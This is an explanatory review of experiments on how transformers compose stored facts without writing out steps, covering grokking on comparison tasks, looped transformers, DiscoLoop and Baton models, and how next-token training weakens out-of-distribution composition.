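Suppose the training data omit Anna's and Ben's ages but state that Anna is younger than Carl, who is 40, and that Ben is older than Dora, who is 45. It follows that Anna is younger than Ben. Showing this requires finding Carl and Dora, comparing their ages, and joining the three comparisons into a chain. Wang and colleagues chose only test questions that require two bridge entities, like Carl and Dora, with equal numbers of "younger", "contemporary" and "older" answers.

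The training set contained 563,000 facts:

- 18,000 values of ID facts
- 437,000 comparisons between ID entities
- 108,000 comparisons between an ID and an OOD entity

The training data included only a random 3 per cent of the possible comparisons. Even so, each of the 2,000 withheld values is involved in about 54 of them, which is usually enough to work out the value. A single answer of "contemporary" with someone whose age is known determines it, as do comparisons with people whose ages are just below and just above it. By a rough calculation, the comparisons determine more than 99 per cent of the withheld values exactly.

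The grokked transformer answered 99.3 per cent of the test questions correctly. Wang and colleagues found the same circuit in it as in the ordinary comparison model. To find out what the lower layers retrieve for Anna, whose age the model had never seen, they gave it "Anna, *age*", the format of a single fact. During grokking, the model gradually became able to answer with the correct value, and it eventually recovered most of the withheld values, although it had never been trained to output them.

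The model has already inferred Anna's age during training, so it can compare her age with Ben's as it would any two stored values, without searching for a chain through Carl and Dora when it gets the question. Fitting the data this way requires much less storage, since 2,000 values can replace 108,000 separate comparisons.

The recovered values are also good evidence that comparisons and single-fact questions use the same lookup. The model learned Anna's age entirely from comparisons, yet could give it when asked for it directly. If the two kinds of question used separate stores, training on comparisons would not have taught the model to answer the direct question. Ye and colleagues saw something similar in composition, where a model recovered missing atomic facts from two-hop questions that used them.

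### How comparisons can place people on a scale

Smaller experiments show how a network might work out an order from comparisons. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20 entities. The models saw only comparisons between neighbours in training and were tested on pairs further apart. They fitted the training data almost at once but became accurate on distant pairs only later, at about the time when the vectors representing the entities came to lie close to a line, in the right order.

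Singh argues that weight decay favours such a line. Suppose that the network compares entities by a score s_i, which measures how far the vector h_i of entity i extends in some fixed direction. If every entity has to score at least γ above the one before it, weight decay looks for the smallest vectors that satisfy this:

minimise Σ ‖h_i‖² subject to s_{i+1} − s_i ≥ γ.

Any part of a vector perpendicular to the chosen direction lengthens the vector without affecting the comparison, so the best solution has no such part. All the vectors therefore lie on one line, and the order of neighbours determines the order of distant pairs.

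In Wang and colleagues' harder task, the training data includes the values of the ID entities, so such a line would also be marked with values. Comparing Anna with enough of these entities would determine her value, which the network could then output.

It is less certain that the line causes the generalisation. Singh's measurements show only that the two appear together, and both got worse again later in training. In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained models on comparisons of people's age, height and weight without giving any values, and the vectors again came to reflect the orders. But in their account, a network generalises when its predictions become consistent with rules such as transitivity (if Anna is younger than Carl and Carl is younger than Ben, then Anna is younger than Ben), and the neat geometry usually becomes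 visible afterwards.

Hwang and Park also disagree with Singh about weight decay. Singh's models never formed a line without it, while Hwang and Park trained a network that generalised without it and concluded that it helps but isn't essential. Their test used modular addition, so it does not settle whether comparison needs weight decay.

If models compare values by their positions on a line, close values should be harder to tell apart than distant ones. Singh's models were more confident about distant pairs, even when they answered every question correctly. Wang and colleagues did not report how accuracy varied with the difference between the two values, which would be an easy way to check whether their model compares values this way.

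### An uneven contest with language models

Wang and colleagues gave the harder task to two of the leading language models of early 2024, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They translated the facts into English sentences and put them in the prompt, one attribute at a time. In one version, the prompt contained all the facts about the attribute, 28,200 on average. In another, it contained only the facts within two steps of the two people in the question, which still came to about 5,400. GPT-4-Turbo took part only in the second version because its prompt could not hold all the facts. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

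| Model | Facts available | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Selected facts in the prompt | 33.3 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All facts in the prompt | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Selected facts in the prompt | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| Grokked transformer | Training data | 99.3 | – |

Gemini scored far below the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing when it wrote out its reasoning, mainly because it often output that the facts did not determine an answer. Wang and colleagues counted these responses as wrong, and they made up 70.7 per cent of the total when Gemini had all the facts. Most of the written arguments that did reach the right answer contained invented facts or errors of logic.

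Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence of the power of knowledge stored in the weights, but the small transformer had a large advantage. It was trained on the facts many times, and on more than half a million comparisons in the same format as the test. The language models were given the facts once, in random order, with no training on the task. The small model also can't do any other task, and would need more training whenever the facts changed.

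Some evidence suggests that a network generalises differently when it is trained on an order than when it reads the order in a prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers only on comparisons of neighbouring items. When the order stayed the same throughout training, the models stored it in their weights and could also compare distant items. When each prompt gave a new order, they learned only to find the matching pair and copy its answer, which doesn't work for pairs not in the prompt. But when training also included distant pairs, the models learned to compare them from the prompt, so reading an order doesn't always prevent such comparisons.

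Learning an order in training also lets a model do much of the work before the question arrives. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, first taught small transformers to work out orders from the prompt by writing out steps, then trained them on one fixed order of seven items. For the fixed order, the models needed no more steps for distant pairs than for close ones, and were more accurate on distant pairs. For new orders in the prompt, distant pairs took more steps and led to more errors. The accuracy of 40 human participants followed the same pattern. In the contest, the small transformer had likewise done most of its work before the question arrived, while the language models had to do all of it afterwards.

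The language models' task required many steps but not especially deep reasoning. For each of the two people, a model could go through the 50 or so comparisons that mention them, look up the known ages, and note the highest age below that person's and the lowest age above it. Comparing the two ranges then gives the answer. A model that could reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps should be able to do this, and much stronger models have appeared since 2024. However, there seem to be no newer scores on this task, and Venuto and Venuto, writing in October 2026, still cite the original result as a case where answering from stored knowledge succeeds and written reasoning does poorly.

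## Does reusing the same layers repair composition?

If composition fails because the upper layers have no copy of an OOD fact, one remedy is to let them use the lower layers' weights. Wang and colleagues concluded from the circuit they found that transformers need to share memory across layers. They suggested either adding a memory that every layer can read or using recurrence, which means running the same layers again. Later researchers have mostly tried recurrence, using looped transformers.

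### The failed question in two passes

A looped transformer has one stack of layers, f, and applies it R times:

H⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = f(H⁽ʳ⁾), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1.

H⁽⁰⁾ contains the token vectors at all positions, and the network predicts the answer from H⁽ᴿ⁾. Four layers applied twice do as much computation as an ordinary eight-layer network, but with half as many layer weights. The model generates no tokens between repetitions, so they are all part of one forward pass and the reasoning is still implicit.

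Suppose again that both facts behind "Barack's wife was born in" are OOD. The stack has learned from the single facts to turn "Barack, *wife*" into Michelle and "Michelle, *born in*" into 1964. Like the lower layers of an ordinary network, the first pass leaves Michelle at the position of *wife* and the relation at *born in*. In the second pass, attention brings Michelle to the position of *born in*, and the feed-forward blocks that store her birth year run again. Her birth year therefore doesn't need to have been a second hop in training.

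One copy of each fact can now serve both hops, so the generalising circuit needs to store only 40,000 facts instead of about 78,000. At φ = 7.2, the memorising circuit stores nearly eight times as many facts as the generalising circuit, compared with four times in an ordinary network.

When the model learns the single fact, the stack receives the vector of the token "Michelle". In the second pass of a two-hop question, it receives the vector that the first pass produced at the position of *wife*. Reusing the layers therefore works only if the two vectors are similar enough for the same weights to respond to both.

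### Sharing weights between two halves

Wang and colleagues ran the first test. They made the first four and last four layers of their eight-layer network share weights, which amounts to running four layers twice, and trained it with 2,000 entities and φ = 12.6. The model began to answer questions with two OOD facts, which none of their ordinary models had done, but its OOD accuracy rose much more slowly than its ID accuracy.

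In April 2026, Kohli and colleagues tested the idea more fully, on a dataset of the same size with φ = 7.2. They trained a four-layer stack with one, two, four or eight passes. They initialized the last matrix of each attention and feed-forward block to zero, so every layer left its input unchanged at the start of training. This keeps training stable when the model applies the same weights many times in a row.

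With one pass, the model never learned to answer OOD questions. With two passes, it learned to after about 7,000 epochs (an epoch is one run through the training data), and with four passes, after about 2,000. The four-pass model also learned in less real time, although each training step required more computation. These counts are rough, since the paper elsewhere gives a figure nearer 10,000 epochs for the four-pass model's success on OOD questions.

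As a baseline, Kohli and colleagues trained an ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as four layers run twice. It failed on OOD questions, as the ordinary four-layer network did, so the benefit comes from reusing the weights rather than from the extra computation.

The looped model learned in three stages:

1. It memorised the training questions. It could give their answers although the logit lens didn't reliably show the bridge entity.
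2. The bridge became readable, and the model began to answer new ID questions.
3. Only when ID accuracy was nearly perfect did the model begin to answer OOD questions.

Kohli and colleagues also tested whether the bridge vector was enough to restore the answer. They altered the head entity and first relation, which spoiled the answer, then put back the original vector at the first relation's position, one layer at a time. On OOD questions, restoring it after any layer of the first pass helped recover the right answer. So the second pass uses what the first pass finds, even when neither fact was part of a training chain.

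The third stage took a long time. At the original batch size, 7,000 epochs is about 4.3 million steps, more than twice the longest run in the original study. The storage explanation does not predict this delay, because a model that answers ID questions in two passes already stores every OOD fact in the weights its second pass uses.

### Longer chains and too many passes

If each pass can perform another lookup, a looped model might follow longer chains than it saw in training by running more passes. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and 10 relations. They began with two-hop questions and added the next length whenever the model reached 95 per cent accuracy on new questions of the current length.

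Models trained with more passes learned longer chains. A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight learned chains of up to 16. Neither could go much further with the same number of passes. With more passes at test time and no further training, the two models reached 17 and 24 hops, respectively. Models trained with four passes or fewer did not benefit from extra passes at test time.

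The eight-pass model had also trained on longer chains, which could explain part of its lead. When every model trained on chains of at most 12 hops, the six-pass model reached 14 hops and the eight-pass model 19. A model whose number of passes varied at random between two and eight during training also reached 19.

Extra passes eventually do harm, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. They measured the margin between the score of the right answer and that of its strongest competitor. The margin grew for a number of passes, peaked, and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, leaving less room for error. Training with a varying number of passes slowed the decline, but feeding the original question back in at every pass, a remedy from earlier work, did not solve the problem. Kohli and colleagues added a rule that stops the model when its predicted probabilities barely change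 from one pass to the next and are concentrated on few answers, because the first condition alone often stopped it too early.

A model can answer a question about a long chain correctly without following the whole chain. In an earlier version of the dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops seemed to succeed at 80. But when Kohli and colleagues swapped hidden states in a 60-hop question, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. Chains that start with different people can merge, for example when several people share an employer, and after enough steps the starting point hardly matters. In the final dataset, chains can't merge because no two entities have the same object for the same relation.

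The second is that the longer chains used only ID facts. These results show that a looped model can repeat a familiar kind of lookup more times than it did in training, but not that it can use OOD facts in a long chain.

### How complete is the repair?

Zili Zhang and colleagues tested all four kinds of two-hop question. Their diagnosis of the ordinary model was that single facts don't prepare its upper layers for a lookup, and sharing weights between the two halves gives those layers the preparation of the lower ones. They trained networks of the GPT-2 design and of the newer Llama design at φ = 7.2. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

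| Network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 type, invented facts | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama type, invented facts | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-2 type, Wikidata text | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama type, Wikidata text | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The Wikidata rows come from sentences about real entities. Zili Zhang and colleagues chose 100 well-connected people from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts with accompanying text, and added everything directly linked to them. This gave 16,184 facts, with enough connections between them to build training chains at φ = 7.2. No single answer could account for more than a fifth of the chains for any pair of relations, so a model that guessed the most common answer from the relations alone would score far below 60 per cent.

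An ordinary network scores about zero on IO and OO questions, so this is a large but incomplete improvement. If the two hops failed independently, OO accuracy would be roughly the product of OI and IO accuracy. For the Llama network on invented facts, that product is 82 per cent, but OO accuracy is 54 per cent. In the other three rows, OO accuracy is about 10 percentage points below the product. An OOD first hop seems to do little harm when the second hop is well practised, and more when it isn't. This would make sense if an OOD first hop produces a slightly unusual vector for Michelle, which a well-practised lookup can handle better.

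The figure of 84 per cent may be somewhat high. In another comparison in the same paper, the shared eight-layer model gets only about 60 per cent on OO questions and 80 per cent on OI. Accuracy also depends on the number of layers. With two layers run twice, training was unstable and OO accuracy reached only about 10 per cent. Networks of 16 and 24 layers did better than the eight-layer one and learned faster. Zili Zhang and colleagues suspect that the smallest network lacked capacity. Having only two layers to complete each lookup could also explain its poor result, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

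Their measurements support the idea that the form of the bridge vector matters. At the end of the looped network's first pass, the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the embedding of the token "Michelle", against 0.35 at the same layer of an ordinary network. After one more layer, they compared the bridge vector with the vector that "Michelle" produces after the first layer when it is the subject of a single fact. The similarity was 0.81 in the looped network and about zero in the ordinary one. Training had moved the bridge vector towards the form in which an entity normally enters the stack, though no term in the loss directly rewarded this.

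### A bridge that is readable but in the wrong form

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (July 2026) examined a looped model in which this alignment had not gone as far. They used a harder split, with two graphs that had no entities in common instead of one graph with 5 per cent of its facts set aside. Each graph had 500 entities and 5,000 facts, and both used the same 50 relations. Training included all 10,000 facts from both graphs and 10,000 two-hop chains from the first graph (φ = 2). The OOD questions were all about the second graph.

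In the original dataset, Michelle is the bridge in many training chains, so the second lookup is trained on her vector, even if never together with *born in*. In the two-graph version, no entity from the second graph is a bridge in training.

After 3,000 epochs, the plain looped model correctly answered every training question but only 71.1 per cent of new ID questions and 8.3 per cent of OOD questions. To find the fault, Fu and colleagues read the model's predictions after the first pass. The model could already recall each individual fact by then, so its weights contained both facts needed for each OOD question. It correctly answered only 8.8 per cent of the two-hop training questions after that pass, so it was mostly using the second pass to compose rather than memorising answers in the first.

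The model also identified the correct bridge entity in the first pass, giving it a probability of about 1.000 on both ID and OOD questions. But the cosine similarity between the bridge vector and the entity's embedding was only 0.327 on ID questions and 0.266 on OOD questions.

These figures are compatible because the probability depends on how much better Michelle scores than other tokens, not on how much of the vector represents her. Her score is

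‖h‖ · ‖W[Michelle]‖ · cos(h, W[Michelle]),

where h is the bridge vector, W[Michelle] is her embedding, and ‖ ‖ stands for length. Suppose that the two lengths multiply to 50 and the cosine is 0.3. Michelle then scores 15. If the other 1,049 tokens score around zero, her probability is above 0.999. But a cosine of 0.3 means that only 9 per cent of the vector's squared length lies in her direction. The output layer can ignore the rest, while the second pass receives all of it.

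To test whether this mismatch caused the errors, Fu and colleagues changed the vector at the first relation's position between the two passes:

h ← (1 − α) h + α · Norm(W[b*]).

Here b* is the entity that the model ranks first at that position, so the change adds no outside information. Without retraining, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent with α = 0.1, and both ID and OOD accuracy came close to 100 per cent with α at about 0.5.

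With the same weights and the same stored facts, the model went from failing on most OOD questions to answering nearly all of them. This is strong evidence that the plain looped model lacked only a bridge vector in the right form. The experiment doesn't show whether mixing in the embedding helps because the original vector contains too little information about Michelle or too much other information, since the mixture changes both.

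*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* reports the reverse test. Tianyi Zhang and Chen had built a looped model that gives the second pass the bridge as an embedding, and it answered 99 per cent of OOD questions correctly when trained on answers alone. They then trained a version that passed on the hidden state instead, rescaled to the usual length of an embedding. OOD accuracy never rose above 3 per cent in any of four runs, although the first pass still identified the right bridge on at least 99.9 per cent of OOD questions. ID accuracy was still 92 to 94 per cent. Evidently, a second pass can learn to read hidden states for entities that serve as bridges in training and still be unable to read them for other entities.

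That result may also explain the long wait before the third stage. Sharing weights allows a model to use one copy of each fact for both hops, but doesn't force it to. The stack could store (Michelle, *born in*, 1964) once for the token "Michelle" and again for the vector that the first pass produces. Such a model would answer ID questions and fail on OOD ones, like an ordinary network. Weight decay should eventually favour the single copy, because it needs less storage, but the model would have to change the form of its bridge vectors to use that copy. Nobody has traced this change through training.

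### Passing on the embedding

Fu and colleagues turned their intervention into an architecture called DiscoLoop, short for a loop that carries both discrete embeddings and continuous hidden states. After each pass except the last, it updates the vector h at every position:

h̃ = h + α · RMSNorm(Φ(h)), where Φ(h) = Σ p_v(h) W[v].

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Here p_v(h) is the probability the model gives v when it reads h as a prediction, and W[v] is that token's embedding. RMSNorm rescales the result to a standard size. If h predicts Michelle with near certainty, Φ(h) is almost exactly Michelle's embedding. If the prediction is split among several tokens, Φ(h) is a weighted average of their embeddings. The original vector h stays in the sum, so the model keeps any information a single token can't express. The strength α can be fixed, or learned separately for each position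 from the decoded content.

On the two-graph task, DiscoLoop reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both ID and OOD questions. Both accuracies passed 80 per cent at around epoch 500. Until then, the model had answered the two-hop training questions correctly after one pass, presumably from memory. Its first-pass accuracy on those questions fell towards zero just as its accuracy on new questions jumped, so the model was now composing the facts in the second pass. The plain looped model changed in the same way, but later and less completely.

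Fu and colleagues found about 95 per cent accuracy on OOD questions using invented names in simple English sentences. They also trained models with three passes on a mixture of 5,000 two-hop and 5,000 three-hop questions. DiscoLoop answered almost all new three-hop ID questions and about 65 per cent of three-hop OOD questions, on which the plain looped model stayed near zero. The same DiscoLoop model reached about 90 per cent on two-hop OOD questions. In a three-hop question, the model has to pass on two bridge entities instead of one, so any remaining mismatch has two chances to cause an error.

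Tianyi Zhang and Chen could not reproduce the main result with DiscoLoop as described. They used the same format and data design but had to choose the model size and training settings themselves, because the original paper does not specify them. Their ordinary models and plain looped models gave ID results close to the published ones, but DiscoLoop reached only 11 per cent on ID questions and zero on OOD questions.

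Tianyi Zhang and Chen traced the failure to the last position. DiscoLoop decodes the prediction there as well, so the second pass receives the first pass's prediction of the final answer and can copy it. Once a model has memorised its training questions, copying is enough to answer them, and training no longer pushes it to compose. When they removed the added embedding at that position only, two runs reached 97 and 100 per cent accuracy on OOD questions. Replacing the decoded bridge with another entity changed the answer to match that entity in at least 94 per cent of cases, which confirms that these models were composing. However, when the learning rate stayed constant after the warm-up instead of falling gradually, OOD accuracy peaked above 95 per cent but ended at 43 and 13 per cent.

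So the replication supports the idea of passing on the bridge's embedding but casts doubt on doing so at every position. How the original runs avoided the copying is unknown. The unmodified version also failed when Tianyi Zhang and Chen wrote the facts as sentences.

Fu and colleagues also trained three language models of 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of educational and mathematical text. Each ran its 24 layers four times. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 over seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for the plain looped model and 49.8 for PonderLM, a design that carries only embeddings from pass to pass. Because they trained only one model of each kind, DiscoLoop's 1.2-point gain over the plain looped model could partly reflect chance. The benchmarks test skills such as reading comprehension and answering science questions, and none of them isolates the composition of stored facts,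 so the gain is not evidence that DiscoLoop composes OOD facts in ordinary text.

### Why do plain looped models succeed in some studies and fail in others?

The results for plain looped models, without any added embedding, look contradictory until one compares the training data:

| Study | φ | OOD facts | Passes | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 12.6 | 5% of one graph | 2 | – | Rises slowly |
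| Kohli and colleagues | 7.2 | 5% of one graph | 2, 4 or 8 | Near-perfect | Succeeds, but late |
| Zili Zhang and colleagues, invented facts | 7.2 | 5% of one graph | 2 | 100% | 54–84% |
| Tianyi Zhang and Chen, sentences | 4 | A separate graph | 2 | 100% | About 1% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2 | A separate graph | 2 | 71% | 8% |
| Tianyi Zhang and Chen, symbols | 2 | A separate graph | 2 | 78% | 0% |

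Every success used at least 7.2 chains per ID fact, and every failure used 4 or fewer. Fu and colleagues trained on only two, so each fact was a second hop only about twice on average. Tianyi Zhang and Chen suggest that plain looped models may need more. When they doubled the ratio from 2 to 4 in their sentence format, while still training on answers alone, ID accuracy rose from 20 to 100 per cent but OOD accuracy hardly changed.

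Besides the ratio, all the failures also differed in their OOD entities, which came from a separate graph and had never been bridges in training. The second pass therefore had to retrieve an unpractised fact and also read a form of each entity that no training question had taught it to use. Fu and colleagues give this as one reason their test is harder than that of Kohli and colleagues.

Fu and colleagues also stopped training after 3,000 epochs, less than half the number that the two-pass model of Kohli and colleagues needed. The gap is wider in training steps, because the two-graph training set is much smaller. In the reruns by Tianyi Zhang and Chen, 3,000 epochs at φ = 2 came to 120,000 steps, compared with roughly 4.3 million for the two-pass model. Some of the models that failed might not have reached the third stage yet.

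The cosine similarities fit any of these explanations, because more chains, practice with the same entities as bridges, or longer training could each bring the bridge vectors closer to the entities' embeddings. At the end of the first pass, the similarity between the two was 0.68 in the looped model of Zili Zhang and colleagues, which answered most OO questions, and about 0.3 in the one that mostly failed.

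The two-graph design could separate these causes. Every entity has 10 facts, so φ can go up to 10. Researchers could raise φ from 2 to 7.2 while keeping the entities separate. In another run, they could keep φ at 2 but train for several million steps. If OOD accuracy stayed low in both runs, the most likely cause would be the lack of training with those entities as bridges. A plain looped model would then need help with the form of the bridge, no matter how much it trained on other entities.

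## Does the repair hold when the model is trained on every word?

In their tests of two-hop composition, Wang and colleagues, Kohli and colleagues, and Fu and colleagues trained looped models to predict only the last token of each example. Language models learn to predict every token, so the network also has to predict the next word at the position where it would find the bridge entity. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Tianyi Zhang and Chen tested whether a looped model can still compose OOD facts when trained this way. Some of their models could, but lost much of the ability as training continued.

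### The targets in one sentence

Tianyi Zhang and Chen used the two-graph design from *DiscoLoop*, in which no entity from the second graph is a bridge in training. They wrote the facts in an invented mini-language where each entity and relation is one token, and the only other tokens are *'s*, *is* and the full stop. A single fact reads "Barack 's wife is Michelle ." and a two-hop fact reads "Barack 's wife 's birthplace is Chicago ."

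The answer-only loss trains the model on the token after *is* and nothing else. The next-token loss averages over every token after the first. In the two-hop sentence, that gives seven targets:

| Text so far | Next token | Could another token follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Barack | 's | No |
| Barack 's | wife | Yes, any of Barack's relations |
| Barack 's wife | 's | Yes, *is* |
| Barack 's wife 's | birthplace | Yes, any of Michelle's relations |
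| Barack 's wife 's birthplace | is | No |
| Barack 's wife 's birthplace is | Chicago | No |
| Barack 's wife 's birthplace is Chicago | . | No |

In the single fact, the fourth token is *is*, and the network has to predict "Michelle" next. In the two-hop sentence, the fourth token is the second *'s*, and the network has to predict *birthplace*. Finding Michelle still helps, because only 10 of the 50 relations apply to her, but the vector at this position has to end up predicting one of those 10, not her name. If the model feeds that prediction into its second pass, the second pass gets *birthplace* where it needs Michelle. The answer-only loss sets no target at this position, so the vector can represent her.

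### The Baton models

Measuring how next-token training affects composition requires a model that composes OOD facts under the answer-only loss. In the mini-language, a plain looped model (four layers run twice), an ordinary eight-layer model and DiscoLoop all failed to do so. None answered more than 1.2 per cent of OOD questions correctly under either loss, and their ID accuracy stayed below 32 per cent.

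Tianyi Zhang and Chen therefore built a family of looped models called Baton, which pass the bridge to the second loop as a token embedding. Each position has an extra vector, called a slot, which holds the embedding of that position's token during the first loop. Between loops, the model predicts a token from a hidden state and writes that token's embedding into the slot. DiscoLoop computes the same embedding but adds it to the position's main vector. Baton keeps it in the slot, and the main vectors can read only the slots of earlier positions.

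The three versions differ in which hidden state fills the slot:

- Baton-H uses the main vector, which also has to predict the next token.
- Baton-Q₀ uses a helper vector that has no target of its own. The helper starts out as the embedding of *is*, so at the second *'s* it can treat "Barack 's wife" as the start of a single fact and find Michelle.
- Baton-Q uses a similar helper but stores the bridge one position earlier, at *wife*.

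Tianyi Zhang and Chen trained each version four or six times for 3,000 epochs. The figures below are average OOD accuracies in per cent. The peak is the highest average over any 250 epochs, and the end is the average over the last 500.

| Model | Answer-only: peak | Answer-only: end | Next-token: peak | Next-token: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Baton-Q | 85 | 29 | 69 | 12 |
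| Baton-Q₀ | 99 | 99 | 78 | 49 |

Baton-H failed completely under the next-token loss, as one would expect if its slot receives a relation instead of the bridge. Baton-Q₀ avoids that problem and learned to compose OOD facts in all six runs. But its final accuracy ranged from 14 to 86 per cent, while the worst answer-only run ended at 96 per cent.

Stopping training at the right moment would have helped here, whereas in the earlier grokking experiments, stopping too soon would have meant missing the generalisation. In four of the six runs, the best saved copy of Baton-Q₀ answered at least 92 per cent of OOD questions correctly. Choosing that copy requires OOD questions with known answers, because accuracy on ID questions stayed near 100 per cent and would not have shown when to stop.

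### Three conditions for composing OOD facts

Tianyi Zhang and Chen explain which models succeed by three conditions:

1. Both hops use the same computation that answers single facts.
2. The second hop receives the bridge as a token embedding, just as the network receives a name in a single fact.
3. The position that gives the final answer cannot read a decoded copy of the answer from the first pass.

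The ordinary eight-layer model does not meet the first condition because its upper layers need their own copies of the facts. Baton-H also fails to meet it when trained with the next-token loss. The plain looped model does not meet the second condition.

The third condition matters because an example no longer trains the second pass to look anything up once the model answers it by copying. Single facts are the only examples that could train that lookup for entities in the second graph.

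Baton-Q breaks this condition by accident. In "Barack 's wife is Michelle", its helper retrieves Michelle during the first pass and stores it at *wife*, just before the position where the model predicts the answer. To test whether the model copied the answer from that slot, Tianyi Zhang and Chen wrote a different entity into it. Early in training, at epoch 500, between 24 and 43 per cent of answers about the second graph changed to match. By the end, under the answer-only loss, at least 98 per cent did. No answers about the first graph changed at the end of training, because two-hop sentences had kept the ordinary lookup in use for that graph. These results fit the fall in OOD accuracy from 85 to 29 per cent.

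The conditions came partly from the failures they are meant to explain, so the fact that they fit those failures is weak evidence. Tianyi Zhang and Chen also changed one condition at a time, which is a better test:

- **Restoring the first condition.** They removed a single target from the next-token loss of Baton-H, the relation after the second *'s*. Its peak OOD accuracy rose from 0 to 93 per cent and its final ID accuracy from 3 to 100 per cent. OOD accuracy then fell to 6 per cent.
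- **Breaking the second.** When Baton-Q₀ passed on a hidden state in place of the embedding, it failed on OOD questions, as they had predicted before running the test.
- **Restoring the third.** They hid the slot that Baton-Q had been copying from. Under the answer-only loss, its final OOD accuracy rose from 29 to 80 per cent on average, though one of the four runs still fell from 97 to 44 per cent.

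These results support all three conditions within the Baton family. The second condition is probably not necessary in general, because Kohli and colleagues' plain looped models composed OOD facts without an added embedding after training on many more two-hop facts. Tianyi Zhang and Chen limit their explanation of why the plain looped model failed to the settings they tried, which had two or four two-hop sentences per fact.

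Some declines also occur when all the conditions are met. The main experiments add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Tianyi Zhang and Chen repeated the experiments with rotary positions, a common alternative that encodes position by rotating vectors inside the attention blocks. Baton-Q₀ then ended at 82 per cent even under the answer-only loss, while still meeting every condition.

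### Why does DiscoLoop fail here?

DiscoLoop breaks the third condition, because its second pass can copy the first pass's answer. In Fu and colleagues' own runs, the model stopped answering two-hop training questions in the first pass and began to compose facts instead. But in 32 runs by Tianyi Zhang and Chen, the model learned to give those answers in the first pass by epoch 480 at the latest, and at the end of training it still gave at least 98 per cent of them in the first pass.

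The wording of the facts probably isn't the cause. Fu and colleagues reported success with sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", which closely resemble the mini-language, and the reimplemented model also failed on their original format of bare symbols. When Tianyi Zhang and Chen used that format and replaced the embedding added at the answer position with that of a wrong entity, the model answered every test question with that entity. Replacing the bridge's embedding changed at most 1 per cent of answers in the expected way. Weakening the added embedding, changing the learning rate and increasing weight decay did not help. One of Fu and colleagues' unpublished settings may have prevented the copying in their runs.

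Removing the copying would probably not be enough under the next-token loss. At the second *'s*, DiscoLoop would decode a relation from the main vector, just as Baton-H does.

### Which part of the loss causes the decline?

Baton-Q₀ meets all three conditions under the next-token loss, so something else must explain its decline. The model may be memorising accidental patterns in the training text. Suppose "Barack 's wife 's" occurs twice in training, followed once by *birthplace* and once by *employer*. A model that has learned the facts but treats all entities alike would give each of Michelle's ten relations a probability of 1/10. If it instead memorised the two sentences, it could give *birthplace* and *employer* 1/2 each, which would lower the loss on each sentence by ln 5, or about 1.61.

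The model can also lower its loss by learning which entities belong to the second graph. In the training data, a description of one of these entities is never followed by a second *'s*, so the model lowers its loss by always predicting *is* there.

Because the mini-language comes from a known process, Tianyi Zhang and Chen could calculate these effects exactly. For each token, the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the model's scores, is q − e. Here q is the model's predicted probabilities, and e has a 1 for the token that actually follows and 0 for all others. They split it into three terms:

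q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e).

In this formula, p_train is how often each token follows the same sentence beginning in the training set, and p_ref is the prediction of a model that uses the relevant facts but treats all entities alike. The first term moves the model towards p_ref. The second moves it from there towards the accidental frequencies of the training set. The third is noise, because each sentence shows only one of the possible continuations. This noise averages to zero over the training set but remains even after the model fits the data.

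To remove the noise, they replaced the actual next token with the frequencies p_train as the target wherever more than one token could follow. Using p_ref removed the second term as well. Baton-Q₀ then reached these average OOD accuracies over six runs, in per cent:

| Target where several tokens could follow | Terms left | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token | All three | 78 | 49 |
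| Training frequencies, p_train | First and second | 93 | 73 |
| Even-handed prediction, p_ref | First only | 93 | 58 |
| None (answer-only loss) | None | 99 | 99 |

Noise accounts for part of the drop in accuracy, but accuracy still falls without it. Memorising accidental frequencies is not necessary for the drop either, since accuracy still fell when memorising them no longer helped the model match its targets.

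With p_ref as the target, Tianyi Zhang and Chen traced the whole decline to one position, the second *'s*. When they removed only the target there, Baton-Q₀ ended at 99 or 100 per cent in all six runs. When they added only that target to answer-only training, Baton-Q₀ ended at 37 per cent. With ordinary next-token targets, removing the one at that position raised the peak to 96 per cent, but the model still ended at 61 per cent, so other positions must also contribute.

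### The second hop fails while both facts remain

At the end of training, all 18 runs with targets at every position still recalled every fact about the second graph. In 17 of them, the helper also found the right bridge for at least 86 per cent of OOD questions. Writing the correct bridge into the slot by hand raised OOD accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The failure must therefore lie mostly in the second pass, where the model combines the bridge with the second relation.

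Tianyi Zhang and Chen also read the answer just before the last feed-forward block of the second pass. Under the ordinary next-token loss, OOD accuracy there fell from 50 to 32 per cent between epochs 2,000 and 3,000, while the full model's accuracy fell from 61 to 43, so most of the decline happened before the last block. In some runs that block also turned many correct OOD answers into wrong ones, but it never did so for ID questions.

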